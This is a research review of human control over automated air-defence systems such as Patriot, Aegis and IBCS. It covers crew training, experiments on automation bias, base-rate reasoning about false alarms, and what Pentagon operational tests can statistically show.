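
The 2006 report does not include the number of crews or interviews, so it is unclear how common these problems were. The researchers also knew which accidents they were trying to explain, so they may have been more likely to notice habits that fitted those accidents.

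Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army relied more on automatic mode, staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers and cut their training. Researchers who arrived in 2004 saw the combined result of all three changes, so they could not tell from observation how much each had contributed. To measure the effect of training alone, they would have needed to compare similar crews that used the same mode but had trained for different lengths of time.

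### From operator to supervisor

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains what changes when an operator becomes a supervisor. It reviews research from aviation, factories and other automated work, so its conclusions about missile crews are partly inferences from other jobs.

The field studies divide an operator's work into three kinds: practised physical actions, tasks that follow a known rule, and problems for which no rule exists. Automation takes over most of the first kind and much of the second, which leaves people with the hardest work, as Bainbridge had warned.

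The tasks left to the operator may also have little connection to one another. An operator who handles only disconnected pieces of an engagement struggles to form a mental model of how the system turns inputs into actions. Without that model, the operator cannot predict what the software will do next.

Besides reducing manual skill, automation affects how crew members work together and learn. When software passes information between consoles, they talk to one another less and may be out of practice when they suddenly need to cooperate. Software that filters information can also hide the clues an expert would use, and a novice who never sees those clues cannot learn which ones matter.

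In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues define the control they want crews to keep. Supervisory control is effective if people oversee the automation in fact and not only in theory. "Positive human control" is narrower and means that the decision whether to fire comes from conscious judgement instead of uncritical acceptance of the system's advice. By these definitions, a crew can lose effective control even if every switch works and an officer approves each shot.

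By 2017, American air-defence systems had been subject to a requirement for positive human control for roughly 20 years, but Hawley complains that nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if "a warm body" was at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### How long it takes to train a crew

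The clearest numbers in the Army research are on training time. Hawley and colleagues compared American Patriot crews with Israeli Patriot officers and with civilian air traffic controllers, who also watch many aircraft on a screen and must act quickly. The last column converts their figures into hours, assuming a 40-hour week.

| Job | Time to qualify | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 1,400 |
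| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | About 1,600 |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | At least 5,400 |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | About 4,900 to 6,900 |

They compared these times with an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. The American crews fell far short of this, and they had less actual practice than the table suggests. For example, more than half of the enlisted soldiers' 19-week course covered maintenance.

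But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The Israeli figure includes general officer training and long periods in junior jobs, so it partly reflects how the Israeli military organises careers. Norman's estimate was not specific to air defence. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either the Israelis or the controllers had found the right length, and they have no figures on whether Israeli crews misidentified fewer aircraft.

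Some Israeli practices would be easier to copy than a 31-month programme. Israeli operators trained only for the air battle, took regular practical exams after qualifying, and automatically lost their place on alert duty if they failed.

### What the researchers recommended

Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to change the content of training as well as its length. They said trainers should first study the job as crews now do it, instead of updating an old list of tasks. Trainers should then write simulated battles that force crews to make the decisions they most need to practise, and explain afterwards why each decision was right or wrong. Trainers need many of these battles, because after about three uses a group starts to recognise a scenario and play to beat it.

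The Defense Science Board had recommended adding surprises to training. The researchers agreed, but warned against only replaying the false missiles of 2003, since the next war would produce different faults. Crews should learn the conditions in which the software tends to be wrong, so they can trust it in some situations and check it in others. This requires developers to test the software beyond its normal limits and tell crews where it fails.

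They also wanted crews to train together for longer and operators to make a career of the work. Their model was the Army's warrant officer pilots, who keep flying throughout their careers while other officers move into command and staff posts. But soldiers would spend much longer as apprentices, and units would have fewer qualified crews in the meantime.

Hawley and colleagues recommended in 2005 that designers make the system tolerate common slips, respond clearly to each command, and always show whether the person or the computer is responsible for an action. The last point is relevant to the F/A-18C shootdown, in which an officer apparently did not realise that readying a launcher would let the software fire. The researchers also thought operators should learn to work manually before using automation, so that they have a basis for judging it.

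By 2017 the Army had adopted part of this advice. According to Hawley, instructors taught soldiers to question the system's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in the training. But courses were not much longer, and routine transfers still moved soldiers out of console jobs before they became proficient. The soldiers in Drzymala and colleagues' 2019 report still worried most about poor understanding of the system.

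Hawley's record gives his warnings some weight. He first drafted the 2005 review in 1992, and he recalls a senior member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the draft had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He did not publish the draft, so outsiders cannot check how specific it was. He claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error a design will cause, and admits that they are poor at predicting when or how often those errors will occur.

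### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts studied systems besides Patriot, using documents instead of observing crews. They catalogued 28 systems used by at least 60 states: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six built against ballistic missiles. Each entry lists what the system automates and how its makers have upgraded it. The sources include manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets and press reports.

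Where they could, the researchers recorded how many targets a system can handle at once and how quickly it can fire after detecting one. Several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode. The Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in so little time.

These figures measure how fast the system can act, not how long the crew has to think. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover 15 kilometres. The crew can use part of that time if the system waits for approval, but has only about six seconds to stop a launch if the system is in automatic mode and fires as soon as it can.

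Bode and Watts's catalogue shows what systems can do but not how crews use them. Commanders may rarely allow automatic mode, and their rules of engagement are usually secret. Manufacturers may also exaggerate automation to customers and play it down to diplomats. Bode and Watts therefore describe their entries as indicative.

Bode and Watts combined the catalogue with four case studies covering five shootdowns: Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They concluded that automation had reduced the operators' role while making the remaining role impossibly complex. Hawley and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion, but the two studies are not fully independent because Bode and Watts drew on Hawley's work.

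### Turning three conditions into tests

Bode and Watts want international law to include their three conditions for meaningful control: people must understand the system and its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output. The table suggests how an army could test a crew on each condition, though Bode and Watts do not set a pass mark.

| Condition | Test | Result to record |
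|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the system works | Show the crew the current settings and several tracks, and ask what the software will do with each | Share of predictions that match the software's actions |
| Understanding the situation | Pause a simulated battle, blank the screens, and ask where friendly aircraft are and whether each track is climbing or descending | Share of answers that match the simulation |
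| Capacity to question the output | Mix false tracks with real threats, without warning, and vary the time available | Share of false tracks rejected and of real threats engaged, at each time limit |

The first test could have exposed the 2003 misunderstanding about launchers. Testers would only have had to ask what happens when a launcher becomes ready in automatic mode. The second test covers mistakes like the one the *Vincennes* crew made about the airliner's altitude.

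Testers who measure how well a crew rejects false tracks also need to measure how well it engages real ones, because a crew that never fires would reject every false track. They also need many trials. A crew that correctly rejects all 20 false tracks in a test could still have a true error rate on such tracks of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Varying the time crews have to assess a track would help show whether they fail because they are poorly trained or because the job is impossible. If expert crews reject most false tracks when they have 60 seconds but hardly any when they have six, more training is unlikely to solve the problem. The army would have to detect targets earlier, restrict automatic mode or accept the risk.

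### Army and Navy practice compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Both systems can identify aircraft automatically, recommend targets and fire unless a person intervenes. The researchers argue that, despite the similar technology, the Army taught its crews to trust the system, while the Navy taught its crews to rely on people.

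The Army evidence includes training based on rote drills, confidence left over from the 1991 Gulf War, and guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot. On Navy ships, several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

The contrast is plausible, but the services differ in more than organisation. A Patriot control station has a crew of three, and Patriot crews in 2003 had little time because they were defending against ballistic missiles. Aegis also lets a crew automate its work in smaller steps. The crew can switch on separate rules, called doctrines, to challenge aircraft by IFF in a chosen area, assign identities, remove false tracks or fire. Some of the Navy's preference for human decisions may therefore come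 from the design of Aegis.

The *Vincennes* shootdown only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' argument. The crew overlooked correct data about the airliner's altitude, which is the opposite of automation bias, but officers also accepted the "F-14" label on the large screens without checking where it came from. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. This goes further than the Pentagon's investigation did, since military aircraft could also use the airliner's IFF code.

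The manual also appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how the *Vincennes* crew had trained. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy spent more than ten years studying the accident and concluded that Aegis crews needed more practice in teamwork and in adapting to unfamiliar situations. Some of the caution that Kahn and colleagues found may have been a response to the accident.

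USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their paper, and the incident fits their contrast between the Army and the Navy less neatly. People decided to fire, as Navy practice would suggest. But the operators who had just come on shift wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so they treated missing replies as evidence of a threat. Their error looks much more like the misplaced trust that the paper found in the Army.

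Crews that distrust their equipment are not necessarily more cautious. The 1991 manual instructed crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no correct IFF reply, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that knew its IFF was unreliable could follow that rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

The two Aegis shootdowns are consistent with the broader claim that organisations shape how crews use automation. Aboard *Gettysburg*, the lack of practice with the group and the poor shift handover were organisational failures. The simpler claim that the Army trusts machines and the Navy trusts people does not explain the shootdowns well.

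### Control exercised before an engagement

Hawley, like Bode and Watts, concentrates on the last minute or so before a launch. People also control these systems much earlier, when they decide where a system may fire, at what kinds of target and in which mode. A ship's crew might switch on automatic fire only in a sector with no friendly aircraft, and only against objects that fly like anti-ship missiles. If the crew has correctly judged that only anti-ship missiles will meet those criteria, nobody needs to deliberate about each one.

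Even some opponents of autonomous weapons have accepted this argument. Bode and Watts cite a 2020 document by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against such weapons. The Campaign wrote that Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun seemed to remain under meaningful control because they worked within tight limits, fired at munitions instead of people and allowed a human override. Bode and Watts reply that such limits cannot make up for poor control at the moment of firing. But they also say that meaningful control requires people to deliberate before every attack, which a fast automatic defence does not allow, however well its crew has set the limits.

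Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because crews who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. In that situation, trusting the system too little would be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

Limits set in advance are reliable only when the assumptions behind them hold. The missile criteria that matched the Tornado in 2003 and the order that put launchers on standby before the F/A-18C shootdown were both limits of this kind. They are safest where the surroundings are predictable and the system stays in automatic mode only briefly, and riskier over a battlefield where aircraft return late, damaged or off course.

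Strict limits can also leave a place undefended. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that crews often had too little time to ask for permission to fire at a ballistic missile. No later missiles needed to be shot down, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

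Another weakness of the pessimists' evidence is that they chose many of their cases because something had gone wrong. Suppose crews make 10,000 decisions about whether to fire, and accept the software's advice without checking it in 9,000 of them. If one decision in 1,000 ends in an accident whether or not the crew checks, there will be nine accidents without a check and one with. A researcher who studied only the accidents would find that the crew had failed to check in 90 per cent of them, although in this example checking made no difference.

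Field researchers could correct for this by recording uneventful decisions too: how often crews checked a track, how often the software was wrong, and how often someone caught the error. Even then, crews might check most often when a track already looked doubtful, which would make checking appear more dangerous than it is. To remove that bias, researchers have to control which crews receive wrong advice and when.

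## Experiments on operators who rely on automated advice

Experiments let researchers control who receives wrong advice, but they usually lose some realism. The experiments closest to air defence range from a simulator study with experienced naval officers to online surveys that gave members of the public seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft.

### A new display for Navy crews

After *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first tested experienced officers with the Navy's existing displays in simulated missions near a coast. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.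 They also tended to keep their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

The researchers then built a prototype that turned data already in the ship's system into pictures. One panel plotted the selected aircraft's height and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's. Another showed the planned responses and the best time for each. A third, "basis for assessment", listed the assumptions behind the computer's assessment of the aircraft and the evidence for and against it.

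Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tried the prototype. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft, some deliberately ambiguous.

With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the aircraft that five independent experts considered critical, both early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against an imminent threat, but the prototype made no difference to how many aircraft they warned by radio or illuminated with radar.

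Morrison and colleagues chart most of these results without printing the percentages, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. One exception is the rate at which team members had to exchange sensor data by voice, which fell with the prototype (t = 2.16, 15 degrees of freedom). If the test compared 16 pairs of runs, the average reduction was 2.16/√16, or about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. The 16 pairs came from only eight teams, so they are weaker evidence than 16 separate teams would be.

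The prototype's advantage is more impressive because the officers had far more experience with their old displays. But none of the reported measures counts shots at friendly or neutral aircraft, the error that led the Navy to start the programme. A display that helps crews defend themselves sooner could also lead them to shoot the wrong aircraft more quickly. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but their opinions cannot replace a count of errors.

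The same researchers wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that much work remained on how to design such displays and train people to use them. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned research on combining the two.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The TADMUS teams saw a whole air battle. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied a single decision instead, which let them test 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

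After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten timed rounds. In most of them, the person gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The survey described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

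People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Most of the influences on this rate were small:

- **Difficulty.** People who received AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.
- **Stated testing.** Describing the AI as extensively tested added about 1.7 points.
- **Skill.** With AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.
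- **Background in AI.** The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the last pattern as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. But the figures for changed answers combine people who corrected an error after good advice with people whom bad advice misled. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, where guessing would give 2.5, and so had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to be trained for the task.

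The harder rounds gave people less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came second, so the 3.5-point effect of difficulty cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

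In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. A statistical model estimates that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, although the cadets' figures are based on only 20 errors.

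The researchers think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and a person who can recognise a tail shape is more likely to notice bad advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in other ways, since the public sample answered in 2022 and came from nine countries.

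Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to use good automated advice, was much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. They say they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they seem to have included nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed. Each person had five easier rounds, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,560 rounds for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the 1,592 and 516 analysed. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

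The finding about wrong advice survives this problem, because it counts only people who changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference among young members of the public (11.7 per cent against 11.4 per cent). The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as these, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the percentages.

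The researchers consider the cadets' response well calibrated, but in this experiment "tested" advice was wrong as often as untested advice, so the cadets were trusting a description unrelated to the advice's accuracy. Trusting tested advice would help a missile crew only if the testing had covered the conditions the crew faced.

### Why people follow bad advice and ignore good advice

Checking advice takes time and attention, and people who doubt their own answer have a reason to accept the advice instead. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 experiment by Chong and colleagues in which people with little confidence in themselves relied more on an AI. Some blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and so kept relying on it when it performed badly.

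According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has checked a thousand labels and found them all correct may decide that checking is a waste of effort, stop doing it, and miss the first wrong label.

Laboratory studies of alarms distinguish between responding when an alarm sounds and relaxing when it is silent. When an alarm misses real events, people mainly lose trust in its silence, so they watch the raw data themselves. False alarms make people slower to respond to the next alarm, and in some experiments also reduced their trust in the silence. An air-defence aid that often labels friendly aircraft as hostile could therefore lead its crew to ignore a real attack.

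People do not necessarily reject advice because it comes from a machine. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another person. They often disregarded both.

In the nine-country survey, people who generally distrusted AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, while those who trusted AI were much more likely to follow the tested version. Telling a sceptical crew that new software has passed its tests may therefore have little effect on whether they follow its advice.

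Fatigue can also matter. In one experiment, 22 operators of unmanned aircraft used a target-identification aid with either high or low reliability. Reliability affected trust less than the researchers had expected, and its effect depended on how tired the operators were. The groups were so small that this result is only weak evidence. The surveys provide even less evidence about workload, since respondents had nothing else to do. Every TADMUS scenario was busy, so that experiment could not compare heavy workload with light.

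### One correct alarm in three

Even a very accurate aid can give mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a crew is watching 100 tracks, of which one is hostile and 99 are friendly. The aid correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile aircraft, but also labels 2 per cent of friendly ones as hostile. On average it gives 0.99 correct hostile labels and 99 × 0.02, or 1.98, false ones. The share of hostile labels that are correct is:

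0.99 / (0.99 + 1.98) = 1/3

This aid classifies 98 per cent of all tracks correctly. An operator who knows only that figure could easily mistake it for the share of hostile labels that are right. The operator can, however, trust the friendly labels almost completely, because only about one in 9,700 belongs to a hostile aircraft.

The meaning of a hostile label also changes with the situation, as the table shows for the same aid and 1,000 tracks.

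| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Correct hostile labels | False hostile labels | Share of hostile labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 19.98 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 33% |
| 100 | 99 | 18 | 85% |
| 500 | 495 | 10 | 98% |

A crew that learned to trust the aid during a large raid would trust it far too much on a quiet night, even though the software had not changed.

To separate the one real threat from the two false ones, the operator needs evidence that the aid has not already used. Suppose the crew can ask a flight controller, who identifies 90 per cent of friendly aircraft as friendly but also mistakes 5 per cent of hostile aircraft for friendly ones. After the aid labels an aircraft hostile, the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 2. If the controller does not identify it as friendly, which happens with 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of friendly ones, the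 odds rise by a factor of 9.5 and the probability that it is hostile becomes about 83 per cent. If the controller does identify it as friendly, the probability falls to about 3 per cent.

To be 95 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile, the crew would need evidence 38 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. Two independent checks as good as the controller's would be enough.

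An operator's check of a label adds nothing if it relies on evidence the automated aid has already used, such as a missing IFF reply, just as repeating a label across a network adds nothing. The display therefore has to show which evidence produced the label.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that an officer with complete data would use about 12 variables to judge an aircraft's identity and intent, and that two or three are not enough. For example, naval officers generally do not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly between those heights. Iran Air Flight 655 and the British Tornado were both between them when missiles hit them.

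Hutchins and colleagues also argue that data from a single moment is incomplete, and that the rate and direction of change help an operator judge what an aircraft will do next. A useful display would therefore show a suspicious track's height and speed over time, the age of its last IFF reply and its response to any warnings. It would also help to show how many recent hostile labels were correct, though this is known only if someone later identifies each aircraft.

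### Explanations and confidence displays

The TADMUS evidence panel came close to this kind of display. Officers said that it gave them important information their existing systems did not provide, and that it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. Because the researchers tested all the panels together, it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the teams' better performance. The simpler pictures of height, distance and planned responses may account for most of the improvement.

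Officers also had limited use for explanations. An earlier analysis of their work, cited by Morrison and colleagues, found that 87 per cent of the exchanges used to assess a situation involved matching it to a familiar pattern. Another 12 per cent involved building a story to explain unfamiliar events, which is the task the evidence panel supports. Officers found panels that were mainly text harder to use, particularly a list of alerts.

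Another panel worked much like a confidence display, using coloured squares to show how well an aircraft's behaviour matched the profile of a known threat. The officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers removed it from the next version.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that make people think critically about advice and verify it independently. They also warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

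In the surveys, "high-confidence" advice came with a fixed sentence about past testing, so they did not test a display that gives a different level of confidence for each aircraft. Such a display would also need to account for how common hostile aircraft are. If engineers set its percentages using equal numbers of hostile and friendly aircraft, the aid in the example above would show 98 per cent confidence in its hostile labels, even though only one in three would be correct on a quiet night.

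### How far the results apply to trained crews

The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and received a little course credit for finishing it, regardless of how many aircraft they misidentified. A missile crew has months of training and knows that either kind of mistake can kill people. Training should make crews better at noticing wrong advice. But a short session in which half the advice is wrong cannot produce the habit of trust that may develop over months of correct labels, so the surveys may underestimate automation bias in experienced crews.

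Survey respondents gave their own answer first, whereas a Patriot operator usually sees the software's label before forming any opinion. The survey also reminded respondents of their answer before they made a final choice, which probably encouraged them to keep it. Accepting a label already on the screen takes less effort than changing an answer, which is another reason to expect more automation bias in the field.

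The surveys measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. They could not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a threat because the automation gave no warning.

The mistakes in the surveys were random, but many real failures of automation are systematic, as Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) point out in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*. The broad missile criteria that matched the Tornado in 2003 could have matched any friendly aircraft on a similar path. A crew can learn to recognise a repeated error like this if someone describes it to them, but experience with random errors would not prepare them for it.

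TADMUS is a much better guide to how real crews behave because its participants were experts who worked in teams on a realistic task. But they faced no real missiles, and they used displays from the 1990s. In a stronger experiment, trained crews would see correct labels for long periods, followed by a rare false track of a kind that has occurred in service, and researchers would count both wrong shots and missed threats. Researchers would need about 200 decisions on false tracks with a new display and another 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in wrong shots from 20 to 10 per cent. With eight teams, each would have to face 50 false tracks, and by then they would have learned to expect them.

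## What operational tests have found and what they can prove

In an operational test, ordinary crews use working equipment under conditions meant to resemble combat, so the test is more realistic than a survey or a simulator study. These tests are slow and expensive, and they rarely include more than a few live missile shots. In the United States, the armed services run them, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, approves the plans, observes the tests and reports the results to Congress.

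DOT&E asks whether a unit can complete its mission with the system ("effective"), whether the system is reliable, maintainable and usable enough for service ("suitable"), and whether it can withstand attack, including cyber attack ("survivable"). An air-defence system that hits its targets but breaks down every few hours could be effective but unsuitable.

### From the laboratory to the firing range

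Engineers first connect the software to other programs in a laboratory. They then add real consoles and computers and feed them simulated attacks, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. In developmental flight tests, engineers fire at targets to see whether the design works. Soldiers or sailors then operate the system in a user test, which helps officials decide whether to begin production. An initial operational test comes before full production, and follow-on tests cover corrections and new functions.

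In operational tests of IBCS, the Army's air-defence command system, crews track real aircraft for long periods, fight simulated battles on real equipment, and fire a few interceptors at target drones or missiles. Only the simulated battles can include a large raid.

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* attributes the limits on live testing to safety, security, cost and logistics. Modern missiles outrange the airspace available over American test ranges, and some equipment is too secret to use in the open. The Navy's supersonic target drone cannot yet copy the evasive paths and steep dives of some anti-ship missiles, and the Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to stand in for enemy aircraft.

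Even when a test is feasible, it may not take place. In fiscal year 2016, DOT&E reported that the Navy had postponed Aegis trials against supersonic sea-skimming targets because of weather, schedules and a shortage of target drones. The Navy uses an unmanned ship to test close-in defences, but it expects to retire the ship in fiscal year 2029 and has not settled on a replacement.

### Aegis and CEC in the 2026 findings

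In March 2026 DOT&E reported that Baseline 9.2.3 of the Navy's Aegis combat system was "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and concerns about its availability. DOT&E's assessment of how well this version performs in combat is classified. Tests of the wider Baseline 9 series continued to show unreliable hardware and unstable software in the ship's display system and its SPY-1 radar. The crew sees the air battle through the display system, so these faults matter for control as well as for maintenance.

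Exercises involving the cruiser USS *Chosin* and USS *Mustin* revealed problems in both Aegis and CEC. *Chosin* was using Baseline 9.2.1, so those problems are not direct evidence about Baseline 9.2.3. Mechanical and electrical trouble aboard *Chosin* cut the test short. DOT&E still lacks enough data to judge the Baseline 9 series as a whole, and the Navy expects to finish testing it in fiscal year 2027.

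Testing of CEC is further behind. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), unplanned maintenance and competing duties kept the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford* from completing its planned CEC tests in 2025. DOT&E could not yet judge how effective the CEC versions are on that carrier, on *Zumwalt*-class destroyers or on ships with newer Aegis software. It expects those tests to end in fiscal year 2028, three decades after CEC kept two cruisers from deploying.

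In June 2023, the Navy received USS *Jack H. Lucas*, the first destroyer with Baseline 10, the Aegis version for ships with the newer SPY-6 radar. It began operational testing of Baseline 10 in fiscal year 2024 and expects to finish in fiscal year 2028, more than four years after delivery. The simulation that supports these tests is also due for accreditation in fiscal year 2028, so a delay in the simulation could easily delay the test results.

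### IBCS from 2016 to 2025

Northrop Grumman's staff used IBCS to defeat missile targets in two developmental flight tests in 2015. Soldiers had much more trouble with it in the 2016 user test. DOT&E reported that for most of one phase the screens showed several false tracks, although only one target aircraft was in the air. Workstations froze, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, long enough for an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second to cover about 195 kilometres. IBCS also produced duplicate tracks when it exchanged data over Link 16.

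Before the test, IBCS had run for six to eight hours between failures serious enough to stop a mission. The Army had set 31 hours as the minimum for starting the test, but went ahead anyway. In the test, the system had a 6 per cent chance of running for 72 hours without such a failure, against a requirement of 90 per cent.

These percentages hide how large the gap was. If failures happen at a constant average rate, the chance of running for t hours without one is:

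e^(−t/M)

Here M is the average time between failures. A 6 per cent chance of lasting 72 hours means M is about 26 hours, while a 90 per cent chance requires about 683 hours, so IBCS had to run about 27 times as long between failures. Even a system that met the 31-hour condition would have had only a 10 per cent chance of lasting 72 hours.

A second user test in 2020 went better, and DOT&E saw early signs of improved reliability and stability. In one live firing, the system defeated its targets even though a jammer had disabled one of the network's seven relays, according to Defense News' *Army missile defense battle command system takes out cruise missile threats* (2020). In another that August, it intercepted both cruise and ballistic missile targets, according to Inside Defense's *INSIDER Daily Digest* (2020).

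The improvement did not last through every later change. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air & Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal year 2021, the Army postponed the initial operational test from September 2021 to January 2022 after software testing exposed faults in critical functions. It then split the test in two. Crews ran the first part with known software faults and found more. Engineers revised the software before the second part began in August 2022.

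DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal year 2022 describes two missile flight tests in the first part of the operational test and a third planned for the second part. DOT&E's evaluation, issued in March 2023, is classified, so the public doesn't know whether the corrected system was effective, only that the Army found serious faults and worked on them.

A follow-on test began late, in June 2025, because of problems with the simulation. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025), an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that on 2 October soldiers used IBCS to shoot down two manoeuvring cruise missile targets with one interceptor each. The article calls this the "culmination" of the follow-on test. But in March 2026 DOT&E still described the test as unfinished, because the Army had to repeat some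 of the simulated battles. DOT&E warned that the remaining simulation problems could limit its assessment of the system.

DOT&E asked for better simulation tools as early as 2021 and repeated its call for an integrated set in March 2026. In June 2026, the Army concluded that its existing simulations were sufficient. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with these findings unless engineers had repaired the faults by then.

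### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of all engagements and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

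| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A single failure raises the bound noticeably. With one failure in 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as 15 per cent.

There are ten IBCS flight tests described above: two each in 2015, 2016 and 2020, three in 2022 (counting the planned one) and one in 2025. The Army may have held others, and tests of new radars also involve IBCS. Public accounts report success in five of the ten. At 95 per cent confidence, those five successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. If all ten tests succeeded, the rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

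Both figures make IBCS look more reliable than the evidence justifies. The Army is more likely to publicise a success than a failure, so the five are not a fair sample. The software also changed over the ten years of tests. Of the shots listed here, only those in October 2025 used software from the follow-on test, and even if their two targets count as independent trials, the bound is 78 per cent.

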